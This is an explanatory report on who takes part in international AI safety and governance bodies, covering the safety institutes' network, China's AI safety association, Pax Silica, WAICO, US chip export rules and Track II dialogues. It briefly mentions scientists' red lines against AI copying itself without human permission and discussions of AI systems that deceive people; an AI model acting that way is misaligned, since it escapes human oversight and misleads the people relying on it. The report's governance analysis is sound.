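A host can offer countries something between full membership and exclusion. Shortly before the San Francisco meeting, Adan and colleagues, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, proposed that the network adopt three tiers of membership. They drew on examples such as the Financial Action Task Force and the World Trade Organization.

| Tier | Who would qualify | Rights | Limits |
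|---|---|---|---|
| Core member | States with an established safety institute or an equivalent body | Vote, lead working groups, use all shared resources | Must help run the network and have strong cybersecurity |
| Associate member | States at an early stage, or those that core members hesitate to work with closely | Join working groups, use some resources, sit in on decisions | No vote |
| Observer | Other governments, international organisations, universities, companies, perhaps individuals | Advise on particular projects and use selected resources | No formal role in decisions |

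An invited expert has even less claim to a continuing place in the group, because the invitation covers one meeting or one report and the host does not have to repeat it. Chinese scientists have taken part in official work on this basis. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, for example, served on the advisory panel for the International AI Safety Report, which Britain launched and asked the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to lead.

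Host governments can decide whom to include separately for each working group. A standing group on incidents, for instance, could be limited to core members, while a temporary group that writes one benchmark includes outsiders. Adan and colleagues think temporary projects suit Chinese institutions and AI companies best. If the cooperation goes badly, the problems end with the project, and members learn something about whether to try again.

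For China, they suggested two options. The government could become an associate member, which would resemble its partial access at Bletchley. Or the network could leave the government out and admit particular Chinese organisations or scientists as observers. Their candidates included:

- The Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University in Beijing, whose leaders have often spoken about extreme risks and which organises international conferences.
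- The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a government-backed research centre that built the evaluation platform OpenCompass and a safety benchmark covering biological, chemical and cyber weapons.
- The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank inside the industry ministry that runs its own AI evaluations.
- Individual experts such as the computer scientist Andrew Yao and the policy scholar Xue Lan.

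The main objection is about security. Testers look for techniques that bring out a model's hidden abilities, and a rival could use the same techniques to get more from its own systems. A test may also show how much a model can help with a cyberattack. Adan and colleagues warn that companies may refuse to give an institute access if they expect it to pass on the results. They therefore advise against sharing unreleased models across the network, even among core members.

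Legitimacy is an argument for admitting more countries. The network hopes to influence how the whole world tests AI, which will be harder if most countries have no part in it. But Adan and colleagues accept that countries admitted to a lower tier may resent having less formal status than they expected, and a government as powerful as China's may well prefer staying out to joining on those terms.

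The proposal also leaves unclear whom the observers would represent. A Tsinghua professor can explain Chinese research but cannot promise anything on the government's behalf. The academy inside the industry ministry is closer to policymakers, but admitting it would make it hard to claim that the government had been left out. The proposal works best for technical projects, where nobody has to speak for a state.

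### China's counterpart to the institutes

In February 2025, three months after the San Francisco meeting, a group of Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) alongside the Paris AI summit. Its representatives described it as China's version of an AI safety institute. The fullest account, published by Singer and colleagues in June 2025, draws on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language documents but covers only the association's first months.

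Chinese experts had discussed creating a national AI safety institute for some time. Zeng Yi announced a Chinese AI Safety Network in June 2024, but Araujo and colleagues found that it lacked strong government links. Several Chinese groups then competed to become the national institute. CnAISDA ended the competition by bringing existing organisations together instead of choosing one. They include Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and two bodies under the industry ministry.

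Singer and colleagues identify four main figures behind the association but no single director. Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, has warned publicly that AI could eliminate humanity. Xue Lan advises the State Council, China's cabinet. Zeng Yi has briefed the UN Security Council on AI. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, presented the association in Paris and in a newspaper article, though its website does not list her. The association has its address and telephone number at Tsinghua, where Yao, Xue and Fu work.

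Fu wrote that the association had government support. Singer and colleagues found the claim credible but could not establish which ministry provided the support or how closely it was involved. The association did not appear to have its own staff, research teams or budget, and its website was only in English. Some of its members test models, but the association does not.

CnAISDA gives foreign institutes a point of contact in China, but it is not equivalent to the British or American institute. It can connect them with the right Chinese experts and pass ideas to officials. It cannot order a Chinese company to hand over a model, although the American and British institutes also rely mostly on voluntary access. The larger difference is that those two have their own testers to check results.

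Some governments may find cooperation with Chinese organisations useful enough to pursue. Singapore has worked with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, and the British institute has approached Chinese organisations. Cooperation with the United States is harder because Washington has put the Beijing academy on its Entity List, which restricts exports to foreign organisations it considers a security risk. Even a network that wanted to admit CnAISDA as an observer would have to work around these restrictions.

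### Was it right to leave China out?

China may have been absent from the San Francisco meeting because it never applied, as Stone's objection to Davis suggests, and it had no national institute to send at the time. But Kenya and Australia were included without one, and several Chinese organisations were already evaluating models, so political trust explains the membership better than technical capacity does.

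Trust matters in practice because an institute that shares an unfinished test has to believe that the recipient will not leak it or use it to train a model to pass. A small membership may also help, and CSIS warned that a larger one could make the network less agile and weaken its consensus. But speed is so far the weakest argument for exclusion. Even without China, the members took 20 months to produce their first guidance document. The upheaval in Washington may account for some of the delay, and no comparable network includes China, so it is unclear whether a broader group would have been slower.

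Secrecy is a strong reason to keep China away from unreleased American models but a weaker reason to keep it out of the network, because the most sensitive access does not go through the network. When Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public in April 2026 over fears about its hacking abilities, the British institute was the only government body outside the United States that received access for testing, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. Most of America's partners in the network were left out along with China. Keeping China out of a discussion about benchmark design therefore protects fewer secrets than one might assume from the membership list.

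Excluding China deprives a coalition of expertise, though it is difficult to measure how much. Chinese institutions have tested whether models would help users make dangerous chemicals, but Singer and colleagues say the quality of Chinese evaluations is sometimes unclear. Many leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so foreign institutes can test those models without anyone's permission. They cannot do this with unreleased Chinese models, and exclusion gives them less chance to learn how Chinese testers work. If the two sides measure danger differently, they may find it harder to agree later on whether a model has crossed a limit.

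Exclusion could also encourage China to build rival bodies. Tanner and colleagues think Beijing wants to create an alternative structure for AI governance, and WAICO is the clearest result. But Xi announced his governance initiative before the Bletchley summit, and more than a year before the institutes' network existed, so exclusion from the network cannot have been the original cause of this ambition. CnAISDA was also not obviously a rival. A document it shared at its launch called for the UN to be the main forum, with safety institutes around the world exchanging good practice. Its founders seem to have wanted to take part in discussions among institutes.

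Singer and colleagues credit Bletchley with helping to make AI safety a respectable policy subject in China, because it exposed Chinese scientists and officials to governments that took the subject seriously. They also describe how ideas from the summits reached Chinese developers even though China stayed outside the network. After Western companies and Zhipu made their safety commitments in Seoul, a Chinese industry alliance drew up a domestic version, which 17 companies signed, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. But an outsider cannot help write the tests, and it has less reason to trust the results when another country's institute declares a model safe.

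## How do the United States and China recruit members for rival groupings?

Countries left out of the institutes' network have been invited to join other groupings. During 2026, the United States signed up partners for Pax Silica, and China signed up members for WAICO. Pax Silica is a supply-chain grouping whose members have not promised one another to test frontier models, report accidents or limit what their companies build. WAICO lists safe AI among its aims, but China has so far offered mostly training and technology.

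Pax Silica still matters to anyone trying to build a safety coalition, partly because of the hardware its members make. The Netherlands belongs to it, and Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* also counts Taiwan as part of the grouping. Washington has also considered making its partners choose between Pax Silica and Chinese-led initiatives, so a country that fears losing American technology may hesitate to join a safety body that includes China.

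### Who may join

Pax Silica began in December 2025, when Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, signed its founding declaration. VOA names Japan, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and Israel as the partners that signed with him. By late June 2026, the members included the EU, India, Argentina, the Philippines and Kazakhstan, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026).

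Helberg told the Financial Times that groups such as the G7 and G20 were poorly suited to building networks for AI innovation, as XYZ.pl's *UE podpisała deklarację w sprawie przystąpienia do amerykańskiej inicjatywy Pax Silica* reports. Starting a new group also let the State Department choose the members. American officials talk about "trusted partners", a term that leaves them plenty of discretion. Bean notes that critics object to the absence of Canada and Mexico. Davis's research suggests that the members would be political friends, but resources seem to matter too. When Kazakhstan joined, the United States pointed to its large critical mineral reserves, according to Outlook Business' *China Or US?*.

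WAICO is easier to enter, at least on paper. Russia's foreign ministry has published the founding agreement, and Anna Sytnik (Сытник) reviews its terms in *Интеллектуальное большинство*, a column for the Russian newspaper Kommersant. She sits on a Russian expert council on BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, and sees WAICO as a possible opportunity for Russia but acknowledges its gaps. The organisation is open to all states, and Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* adds that the agreement sets no conditions about political systems or values. Sytnik mentions no vote on applicants, so a government apparently needs only to sign the agreement and approve it at home.

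Twenty-nine countries signed in Shanghai on 16 July. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By 12 August, Foreign Minister Wang Yi counted 38 founding states. Bangladesh chose to be an observer.

After signing, each government must ratify or accept the agreement and notify China, the treaty's depositary (the keeper of its official records). China's legislature ratified it in November. A foreign ministry spokesperson said China was the first country to do so, according to La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro*. The Russian government accepted the agreement later that month and told its foreign ministry to notify Beijing, according to Vesti.ru's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации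 сотрудничества по ИИ*.

It is unclear whether the treaty is in force. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026) gives 26 November as the date it takes effect. But the article gives the same date for the Russian decree accepting the agreement, so Klerk.ru may have confused the two. Treaties that create organisations usually need a minimum number of ratifications to take effect, and if China was the first to ratify in November, the other founders had very little time to do the same before the 26th. WAICO has started to meet anyway. Iranian officials attended what Tehran Times calls its first summit, in Beijing in November.

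### What members promise

Pax Silica's partners have had three separate texts to sign. A country becomes a member only by signing the first, the founding declaration of December 2025. In June 2026, 35 countries, including some non-members, signed a statement on the opportunities of AI. Ten members then signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November.

In the June statement, the signatories pledged to promote regulation that favours innovation, cooperate more on AI and mobilise the private sector, according to ABC Color's *La alianza de EE.UU. para suministros de IA frente a China crece* (2026). The pledge on regulation could matter for safety because, if a government later wants to impose strict testing requirements, Washington or the government's own companies may argue that it promised to do the opposite.

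The San Francisco signatories were the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and Britain. They agreed on two definitions, which Tulsa Today reprints in full:

- Sensitive technologies are the goods, software, materials and knowledge essential to AI supply chains whose theft or transfer would give hostile actors a meaningful military or intelligence advantage, or undue economic leverage. The term also covers technologies whose unauthorised transfer or misuse could seriously threaten the signatories' security.
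- Critical infrastructure is the physical and digital systems that those supply chains run on, including ports, energy, communications and logistics platforms. The signatories are concerned about disruption and hostile control, and also about leaks of the data that passes through these systems.

A government could read the first definition as covering the weights of a frontier model, although the text does not mention them. The definitions do not require any particular method of protection. The working groups would have to work that out, and the State Department has proposed five: policy frameworks that favour innovation, AI adoption in key sectors, supply chain cooperation, safe harbours and supply chain security hubs, and AI security and resilience.

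Helberg expected more signatures within days. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Seoul joins U.S.-led AI pact as Washington rallies allies before Trump-Xi talks* names Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden as expected signatories, and Anews, citing the Financial Times, adds the European Commission. All four had joined Pax Silica itself by the end of June, but there is no public confirmation that any of them signed the later text. On 24 November, *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation*, an editorial in China's official science newspaper, Science and Technology Daily, still described the signatories as the United States and nine others.

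WAICO's treaty seems mainly about running an organisation. Members pay an annual contribution. They consult one another if they disagree about the treaty, which does not provide for compulsory arbitration. Each member has one vote on the governing council, which seeks consensus but can decide by a two-thirds majority if it doesn't reach one. If all 38 founders voted, any 13 could block a decision.

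Sytnik doubts that equal votes will mean equal influence. The secretariat will be in Shanghai, and whoever prepares the proposals has considerable control over what the council votes on. The members must consider regional balance when they choose a chair and staff the secretariat, but do not have to rotate the posts among regions.

### What members get

Pax Silica members can join shared investments in AI-related projects. Signatories of the San Francisco Declaration also plan a working group on economic hubs that would attract AI investment. These opportunities don't guarantee payments, and their value to a country depends largely on what it can sell. A country with minerals, ports or chip factories has more to gain than one that mainly wants to use AI.

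China made its offer mostly to countries of the second kind. Sytnik lists three promises China made alongside the launch of WAICO: 5,000 training places for people from developing countries, AI application centres set up with regional organisations, and a weather warning system called MAZU for 30 countries. WAICO is supposed to coordinate standards, run joint projects and help members find suppliers. Mchunu (2026), in *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization, With 38 Founding Members*, reports that a foreign ministry briefing put practical cooperation and capacity building in the Global South at the centre of WAICO's work.

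Some members want more than training. At the November meeting, an Iranian foreign ministry official called for all countries to have affordable access to computing power and AI models. WAICO would need a lot of money to provide that. Its council may accept voluntary donations from governments, companies and individuals. Sytnik notes that the treaty does not limit any one donor's share or require a public register of donations. China could therefore end up funding most of the organisation's work, and members that depend on that work would find it harder to vote against China.

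Early membership may also be valuable. The Rio Times' *Brazil Joins China-Led AI Body WAICO as US Stays Out* notes that founding members usually help shape an organisation's first rules. For Brazil, which is writing its own AI law along European lines, this may matter more than a few hundred training places.

Neither the United States nor China has reserved much for members of its own grouping. China promised the training places to developing countries in general, so a country may not have to join WAICO to receive them. American companies can also invest in countries outside Pax Silica.

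### Chips as reward and pressure

Advanced chips would be a much stronger incentive, because the United States can withhold them. On 16 November, the day after the San Francisco Declaration, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security released an export rule. It is meant to stop Chinese companies from renting large amounts of American computing power from data centres in third countries, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

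An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives companies from China, Macau or other places under a US arms embargo more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the US Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) measure of computing power, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). That is equivalent to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

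If a company in Malaysia wants to rent 1,000 H100s to a firm in Shanghai, the supplier needs a licence before it ships the chips. If the Malaysian company already has the chips and later decides to rent them out, it has to obtain authorisation itself. It cannot avoid the limit by dividing the chips among several linked sites, or by renting them to a middleman that trains models for the Shanghai firm. Data centres that already have such customers get 90 days to obtain a licence.

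BIS also requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which it considers more likely than most countries to let chips be diverted. Recipients headquartered in the United States are exempt if they report what they receive. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that the United Arab Emirates faces a similar requirement, except for companies the US government has approved in advance. The law firm also expects immediate disruption for chip designers in Israel, who cannot qualify for one of the two types of authorisation that designers need to avoid a new licence requirement.

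Three of the nine partners that signed in San Francisco learned of new US restrictions the next day. Indonesia and Brazil, which helped found WAICO, face the same licence requirement as Singapore, which belongs to the American grouping, Pax Silica. Membership of Pax Silica evidently does not guarantee access to American chips. One possible explanation is that different parts of the US government are in charge of the two policies. The State Department runs Pax Silica, while BIS says the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the licensing rule.

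A government can still improve its chances of getting licences by controlling exports well and working closely with American officials on enforcement. BIS will consider both when it decides on licences for the five countries case by case. Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power* also reports that the Commerce Department will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may restrict imports from them. Pax Silica members are supposed to cooperate on export controls, among other things, so membership might indirectly help a country get licences.

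The new rule also formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the United States never enforced. The Biden administration had used that rule to sort countries into tiers with different access to chips, so each government would have known roughly where it stood. Deciding case by case gives Washington more room to bargain, but a country that tightens its controls cannot be sure that it will get chips in return, which is a serious weakness for a coalition that wants to use chips as a reward.

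The rule may incidentally help safety, because exporters have to keep records of how foreign data centres check their customers, including who owns those customers. Enforcing a future limit on large training runs would require similar information about who is using large amounts of computing power. But the current checks are designed to find Chinese customers and would not reveal whether an American company was training something dangerous.

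China's commerce ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied and threatened countermeasures, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. China can apply pressure because it dominates the supply of critical minerals, which it has already used as leverage in its trade dispute with the United States. It has also considered restricting foreign access to some of its advanced AI models. Anyone can now download the models whose weights Chinese developers publish, so access to them gives countries no reason to join WAICO. If Beijing restricted the best ones, it could offer access to its partners as a reward.

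### What the two groupings say about safety

Pax Silica's texts are mostly about protecting technology from theft and sabotage (security), and much less about protecting people from the technology (safety). The founding declaration recognises that "trustworthy systems" are essential to the members' security and prosperity, but does not define what makes a system trustworthy. The proposed group on AI security and resilience could address problems of both security and safety, such as the theft of a dangerous model. None of the five working groups lists frontier model testing as its subject.

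WAICO's objectives include promoting "safe, ethical, and trustworthy" AI, according to Tatar-inform's report on Russia's acceptance of the treaty, *Кабмин РФ принял соглашение о создании всемирной организации по ИИ*. At the November meeting, Iran proposed a department for AI ethics, and an Iranian official said some members liked the idea. His colleague from the foreign ministry demanded action against military AI at the same meeting, although the treaty covers only civilian uses.

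So far, WAICO has a broad aim and little technical capacity to pursue it. It wants to help coordinate technical standards, but Sytnik finds no provision for a permanent, independent body of scientific experts. WAICO's members could hire experts or borrow them from Chinese laboratories. If they borrowed them, countries outside WAICO would doubt the experts' results, just as China may doubt tests by the institutes' network.

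The two groupings could also complicate testing by adopting different standards. The Rio Times warns that one bloc might not accept an audit or certificate from the other. A developer would then have to satisfy both sets of rules or choose which market to serve. Neither grouping has published a safety standard, so this is still only a risk.

### Countries in both groupings, or neither

Kazakhstan is the only country known to have joined both Pax Silica and WAICO. Its government describes Pax Silica as an opportunity to attract investment, form technology partnerships and develop high-tech manufacturing, according to LB.ua's *Reuters* (2026). WAICO's agreement does not forbid members to join other groups. NEWS.ru's *Россия и Китай вместе с 25 странами создали всемирный альянс по ИИ* (2026) reports that Kazakhstan's neighbours Uzbekistan and Kyrgyzstan also signed the agreement. Staying out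 would therefore have made Kazakhstan an exception in its region.

The table shows how some other governments have positioned themselves. For India, Saudi Arabia and Egypt, the last column gives Sytnik's interpretation, not an official explanation.

| Country or body | Pax Silica | WAICO | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kazakhstan | Yes | Yes | Wants investment and technology from several partners |
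| Singapore | Yes | Considering an invitation | Has not chosen publicly |
| European Union | Yes | Invited | The European Commission has told national experts about the offer |
| India | Yes | No | Wants to represent the Global South itself |
| Brazil | No | Yes | Joined WAICO while drafting a European-style AI law |
| Saudi Arabia | No | No | Relies on direct deals with American companies |
| Egypt | No | No | Appears to be keeping both options open |

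BRICS members have split over which grouping to join. Seven of the eleven have signed the WAICO agreement, India and the United Arab Emirates have joined Pax Silica, and Saudi Arabia and Egypt have joined neither. The declaration from the September 2026 BRICS summit in Delhi did not mention WAICO.

The US government does not want countries to belong to both groupings. In August, Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter to the 35 countries that had signed the June statement. The draft described Pax Silica as incompatible with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own", and added that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing". It did not name China, and the State Department would not comment on what it called purportedly leaked documents. Reuters could not establish when or in what form the letter would go out.

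The letter would change Pax Silica's rules after countries had joined. Sytnik regards it as a political demand, since there is no formal procedure for expelling a member. Kazakhstan is an obvious country to test the demand on, because the United States could make an example of it without losing a major chip producer. But if Kazakhstan were expelled, the group would lose a supplier of the minerals that made the country attractive as a member.

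The threat would be harder to carry out against larger partners. In October, China invited the European Commission to join WAICO, according to Zerkalo.az, which cites the Brussels outlet Rapporteur. If the EU accepted, Washington would have to either tolerate its double membership or exclude one of the world's largest markets. Singapore's decision could cause a similar problem because the country was among the first to join Pax Silica and also signed the San Francisco Declaration.

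Kazakhstan is still the only country that belongs to both groupings. Science and Technology Daily cites a September CSIS report that found many middle powers "joining everything" in AI regulation. This may be true of summits and dialogues, which require little commitment, but it does not describe these two groupings well. The American warning may have deterred other governments, and some may see little that they want in the second group.

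### How each government defends its grouping

The United States says Pax Silica is for its members and is not directed against anyone. At the launch, the State Department described it as "not about isolating others", according to LatestLY, and said it would reduce dependence on suppliers that might use that dependence to apply pressure. The San Francisco Declaration does not single out China, as a source familiar with the text told Korea JoongAng Daily, but the grouping's purpose is not neutral. In remarks published by the Hudson Institute, Helberg presented Pax Silica as part of a plan to win the AI race and accused America's opponents of using dependency "as a leash". The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* (2026) describes the grouping's purpose as competing with China over AI supply chains.

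Other members give their own reasons for participating. According to Israel National News' *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies*, Erez Askal, who heads Israel's national AI directorate, talks about "Collaborative Sovereignty", the idea that a country can be more independent if it shares the work of securing its technology with allies. The new chip rule complicates this argument because it leaves Israeli designers dependent on decisions in Washington.

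China's main criticism is that Pax Silica divides the world into blocs. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, responded to the San Francisco Declaration by saying that her government opposed closed, exclusive groupings and ideological dividing lines. Science and Technology Daily argues that supply chains restricted to American allies will cost more and deprive other countries' companies of customers. It also quotes a January analysis by Spain's Elcano Royal Institute, which pointed out that Pax Silica had no way to put its principles into practice. This is a fair criticism of the original declaration, and the working groups have yet to show that they can fix this.

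China presents WAICO as the open alternative. At the Shanghai conference in July, Xi Jinping said AI development should be a "symphony" of international cooperation and warned against stretching the idea of national security too far, The Business Times' *Waico* reports. The United States responds that countries cannot be reliable partners in two competing technology systems. Helberg has also criticised the UN's Global Digital Compact for emphasising "digital sovereignty", which he thinks encourages countries to spend money duplicating what already exists.

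In November, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, also invited the United States to join WAICO. He made the offer in a People's Daily article shortly before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization*. The United States is unlikely to accept, because it would have one vote in a Shanghai-based organisation of some 40 countries, none of them in the G7. China loses very little by asking, and a refusal would help it argue that the Americans are the ones who want separate blocs.

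## How do unofficial talks and non-state actors shape who takes part?

Governments choose the members of a coalition, but private experts may have been meeting for years beforehand. American and Chinese specialists began discussing military AI in October 2019, four years before their presidents agreed that the two governments should talk about AI. Experts can persuade officials that a rival is worth inviting, and they influence which foreigners those officials get to know. Companies, foundations and campaigners also try to affect who takes part.

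### How a private meeting can affect an official one

In theory, ideas and people move from unofficial talks into official ones in five steps:

1. A think tank or university finds a funder and picks the participants.
2. The participants try out ideas and wording that commit nobody.
3. They brief their governments before and after the meeting.
4. Officials put some of the ideas on the agenda of official talks.
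5. Some participants become negotiators or found official bodies, where they help decide whom to invite next.

Governments like unofficial talks because they can disown the results. R. David Edelman, a former US official, takes part in talks between the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), he said such talks leave governments with "total deniability". He added that officials have little time for 100-hour dialogues or 50-page studies, so they depend on outsiders for some of their ideas.

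Good evidence supports the third step. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* describes a May 2024 meeting in Thailand, part of a separate series of talks. The American team discussed its plans with Pentagon officials beforehand and expected to meet them again afterwards. Xiao and Zhu (2024), in *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI*, write that Brookings and Tsinghua invited official observers and sent summary reports to government departments. A Track II meeting with official observers is similar to a Track 1.5 meeting.

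The fifth step has happened, but mostly with institutes. Fu Ying, who presented China's AI safety association in Paris, had earlier helped start the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue. Jade Leung moved from Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group with contacts in both countries, to the British AI safety institute, where she became chief technology officer. Yaqi Li cites her as an example in the China Focus essay *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*. The published accounts of the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue name nobody who went on to negotiate for either government. They do show former officials joining the talks, including Colin Kahl, who leads the American team and was once under secretary of defense for policy.

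### The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue

The dialogue grew out of a conference that Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) held in July 2019. Its deputy director, Xiao Qian, recalled in Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025) that the Americans approached Fu after a session on AI. Fu and John Allen, a retired Marine general who was then president of Brookings, set up the project, and the first round took place in October.

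Chris Meserole, who helped launch it for Brookings, worried about an arms race between two governments that barely communicated about AI. He also believed that nuclear norms had started with two superpowers and spread to other countries, and he hoped AI norms would do the same. The founders therefore thought from the beginning that the two strongest states should settle something first and that others could join later.

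The teams have usually met twice a year, in third countries, or online during the pandemic. They had held 11 rounds by January 2025, and Li counts 12. They told the public nothing for the first few years. Meserole thinks this privacy helped build trust, as did dinners and side conversations at the in-person meetings.

Early on, each team wrote memos for the other, including some on how AI systems can fail. Meserole considers the memos among the most useful things the dialogue produced. If each country believes the other doesn't understand the risks, each will expect the other to rush and so have a reason to neglect safety too. The memos gave each team evidence that the other had thought about the same failures.

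The teams also played through crises. Jacquelyn Schneider, who designed many of the scenarios, did not say which country had caused an accident, so that participants could discuss it without defending their own side. In some games, Americans and Chinese played on the same team and tried to stop a mistake by an AI-enabled weapon from escalating. Other scenarios covered autonomous weapons in space and the deep ocean, and the use of large models to advise commanders in battle.

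Their main published product is a glossary. CISS proposed 64 terms and Brookings 42, and the teams agreed on a joint interpretation of 25, according to Tsinghua CISS's *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024). For the first six terms, which included "autonomous weapons systems" and "human-machine interaction", they compared definitions from official American and Chinese documents and did not try to write a shared definition. They published the glossary in August 2024 and updated it in January 2026. Members of both teams also wrote a joint paper, *Steps Toward AI Governance in the Military Domain*.

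By April 2024, the teams had agreed that weapons using AI should comply with the laws of war and remain under appropriate human oversight, and that humans must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. They still disagreed about how to distinguish autonomy from intelligence. The Chinese participants also tended to be more sceptical that AI would match human abilities in all areas, or would do so soon. This could matter for an agreement on frontier AI, because a government that considers a danger unlikely or distant has less reason to accept limits now.

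### Did it prepare the official talks?

Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to start an official dialogue on AI, according to PBS's *China and U.S. envoys to hold 1st top-level dialogue on artificial intelligence* (2024), published on the eve of the first meeting in Geneva the following May. A month before Geneva, Kahl and his colleague Ryan Hass wrote in Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* that the teams had worked discreetly, partly to help the two governments gain the confidence to deal with each other directly. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, credit the teams' talks with helping to lay the groundwork for Geneva but offer no further evidence.

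A participant in the Thailand series similarly told DefenseScoop, on condition of anonymity, that AI would probably not have been among the seven results of the Biden-Xi summit if Track II talks had not first made officials comfortable with the subject. So people from two different series claim some of the credit, and almost all the evidence is their own testimony.

The timing is consistent with the unofficial talks having had an influence, but also with other explanations. ChatGPT had made AI a concern for every government by 2023, and China had signed the Bletchley Declaration two weeks before the presidents met. Showing that the unofficial talks made the difference would require evidence such as an internal memo that passed on their proposals, or an account from an official who changed position because of them.

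The official agenda is also weak evidence of the unofficial talks' influence. The Brookings-Tsinghua teams had spent most of their time on military AI, but Xiao and Zhu expected the governments to avoid the subject in Geneva because it was so sensitive. Xu and Sun (2024) say in *More Voices Would Help AI Dialogue* that the meeting emphasized the safety of advanced systems, whereas MacCarthy and Schonander say it focused on military uses. Hass later called the meeting "shambolic" because the two sides arrived with different expectations of the agenda, so even if unofficial talks made the meeting possible, they did not prepare the governments well for it.

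If the talks influenced official policy, they most likely did so through the principle on nuclear weapons. The two teams publicly reported their agreement on it about seven months before Biden and Xi endorsed human control over nuclear launch decisions in Lima in November 2024. But the United States had already adopted a similar rule in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review. So if the talks were decisive, they probably influenced Beijing, and the Chinese government has published very little about how it reached its decision.

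### Talks among scientists, and talks with officials present

Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, counts 12 Track II dialogues between China and the West, according to Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat who now researches AI safety. Concordia is presumably counting separate series, since the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue alone has had that many rounds. The table shows five of the main unofficial or partly official channels.

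| Channel | Participants | Main output |
|---|---|---|
| Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue, since 2019 | Mostly foreign policy and military experts | Glossary and joint papers |
| International Dialogues on AI Safety, since 2023 | Leading AI scientists from China and the West | Joint statements, including five "red lines" |
| Singapore conference, April 2025 | AI researchers, invited by Singapore's government | Research priorities with 88 signatories from 11 countries |
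| China-Europe dialogue, 2024-2025 | Chinese and European security experts | Summary of four meetings |
| China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue, since 2023 | Chinese officials and experts, American private groups | Proposals on trade, technology and other subjects |

The International Dialogues on AI Safety come closest to discussing limits on frontier AI. The Safe AI Forum, an American non-profit, has organised five, at Ditchley Park in England and then in Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London. In Beijing in March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists agreed on red lines for AI, including that it should not copy itself without human permission. The Shanghai meeting in July 2025 discussed AI systems that deceive people.

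Some of these scientists also have official roles. Yoshua Bengio, who later co-chaired the UN's scientific panel, and Andrew Yao of China's AI safety association were both in Shanghai. If both men accept a red line, it already has an advocate near each of two official processes, though neither man can commit a government to it.

The Singapore conference worked differently because a government organised it. Singapore belongs to the institutes' network, which does not include China, but Chinese researchers signed the resulting *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. A member of an exclusive group can evidently include outsiders in a related discussion without asking the other members to change the group's rules. The signatories agreed on research priorities, which is much easier than agreeing on what companies may build.

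The China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue held its third meeting in Beijing on 25 August 2026, and AI was one of several topics. MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026) summarises a report by China's state broadcaster. The report mentions Chinese government agencies and local authorities, but the only American participants it mentions are private ones, such as the Asia Society. If no serving US officials attended, the Chinese government could hear American views directly, while the US government had to rely on what participants told it.

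Tsinghua CISS's *Summary and Key Outcomes* (2026) reports that it also held the China-Europe talks, jointly with the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation organisation based in Geneva. CISS, a small centre, therefore helps decide which Chinese experts meet both American and European counterparts.

### Who gets chosen

Xu and Sun found that most participants in recent Track II talks on AI were foreign policy and military professionals. Sun is a member of the Tsinghua team that takes part in such talks. CISS's list of 17 team members includes two retired senior colonels, several scholars of international relations and an expert on military law. Only one of the 17 works in an engineering laboratory, and none is listed as working for an AI company. A few other members preferred not to be identified.

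This selection affects which agreements participants can prepare. Experts on crisis management can propose a hotline or a rule about nuclear weapons, but they couldn't agree on how two countries would test a frontier model without people who have tested one. Xu and Sun add that scientists may find it easier to keep politics out of a discussion and concentrate on problems such as benchmarks.

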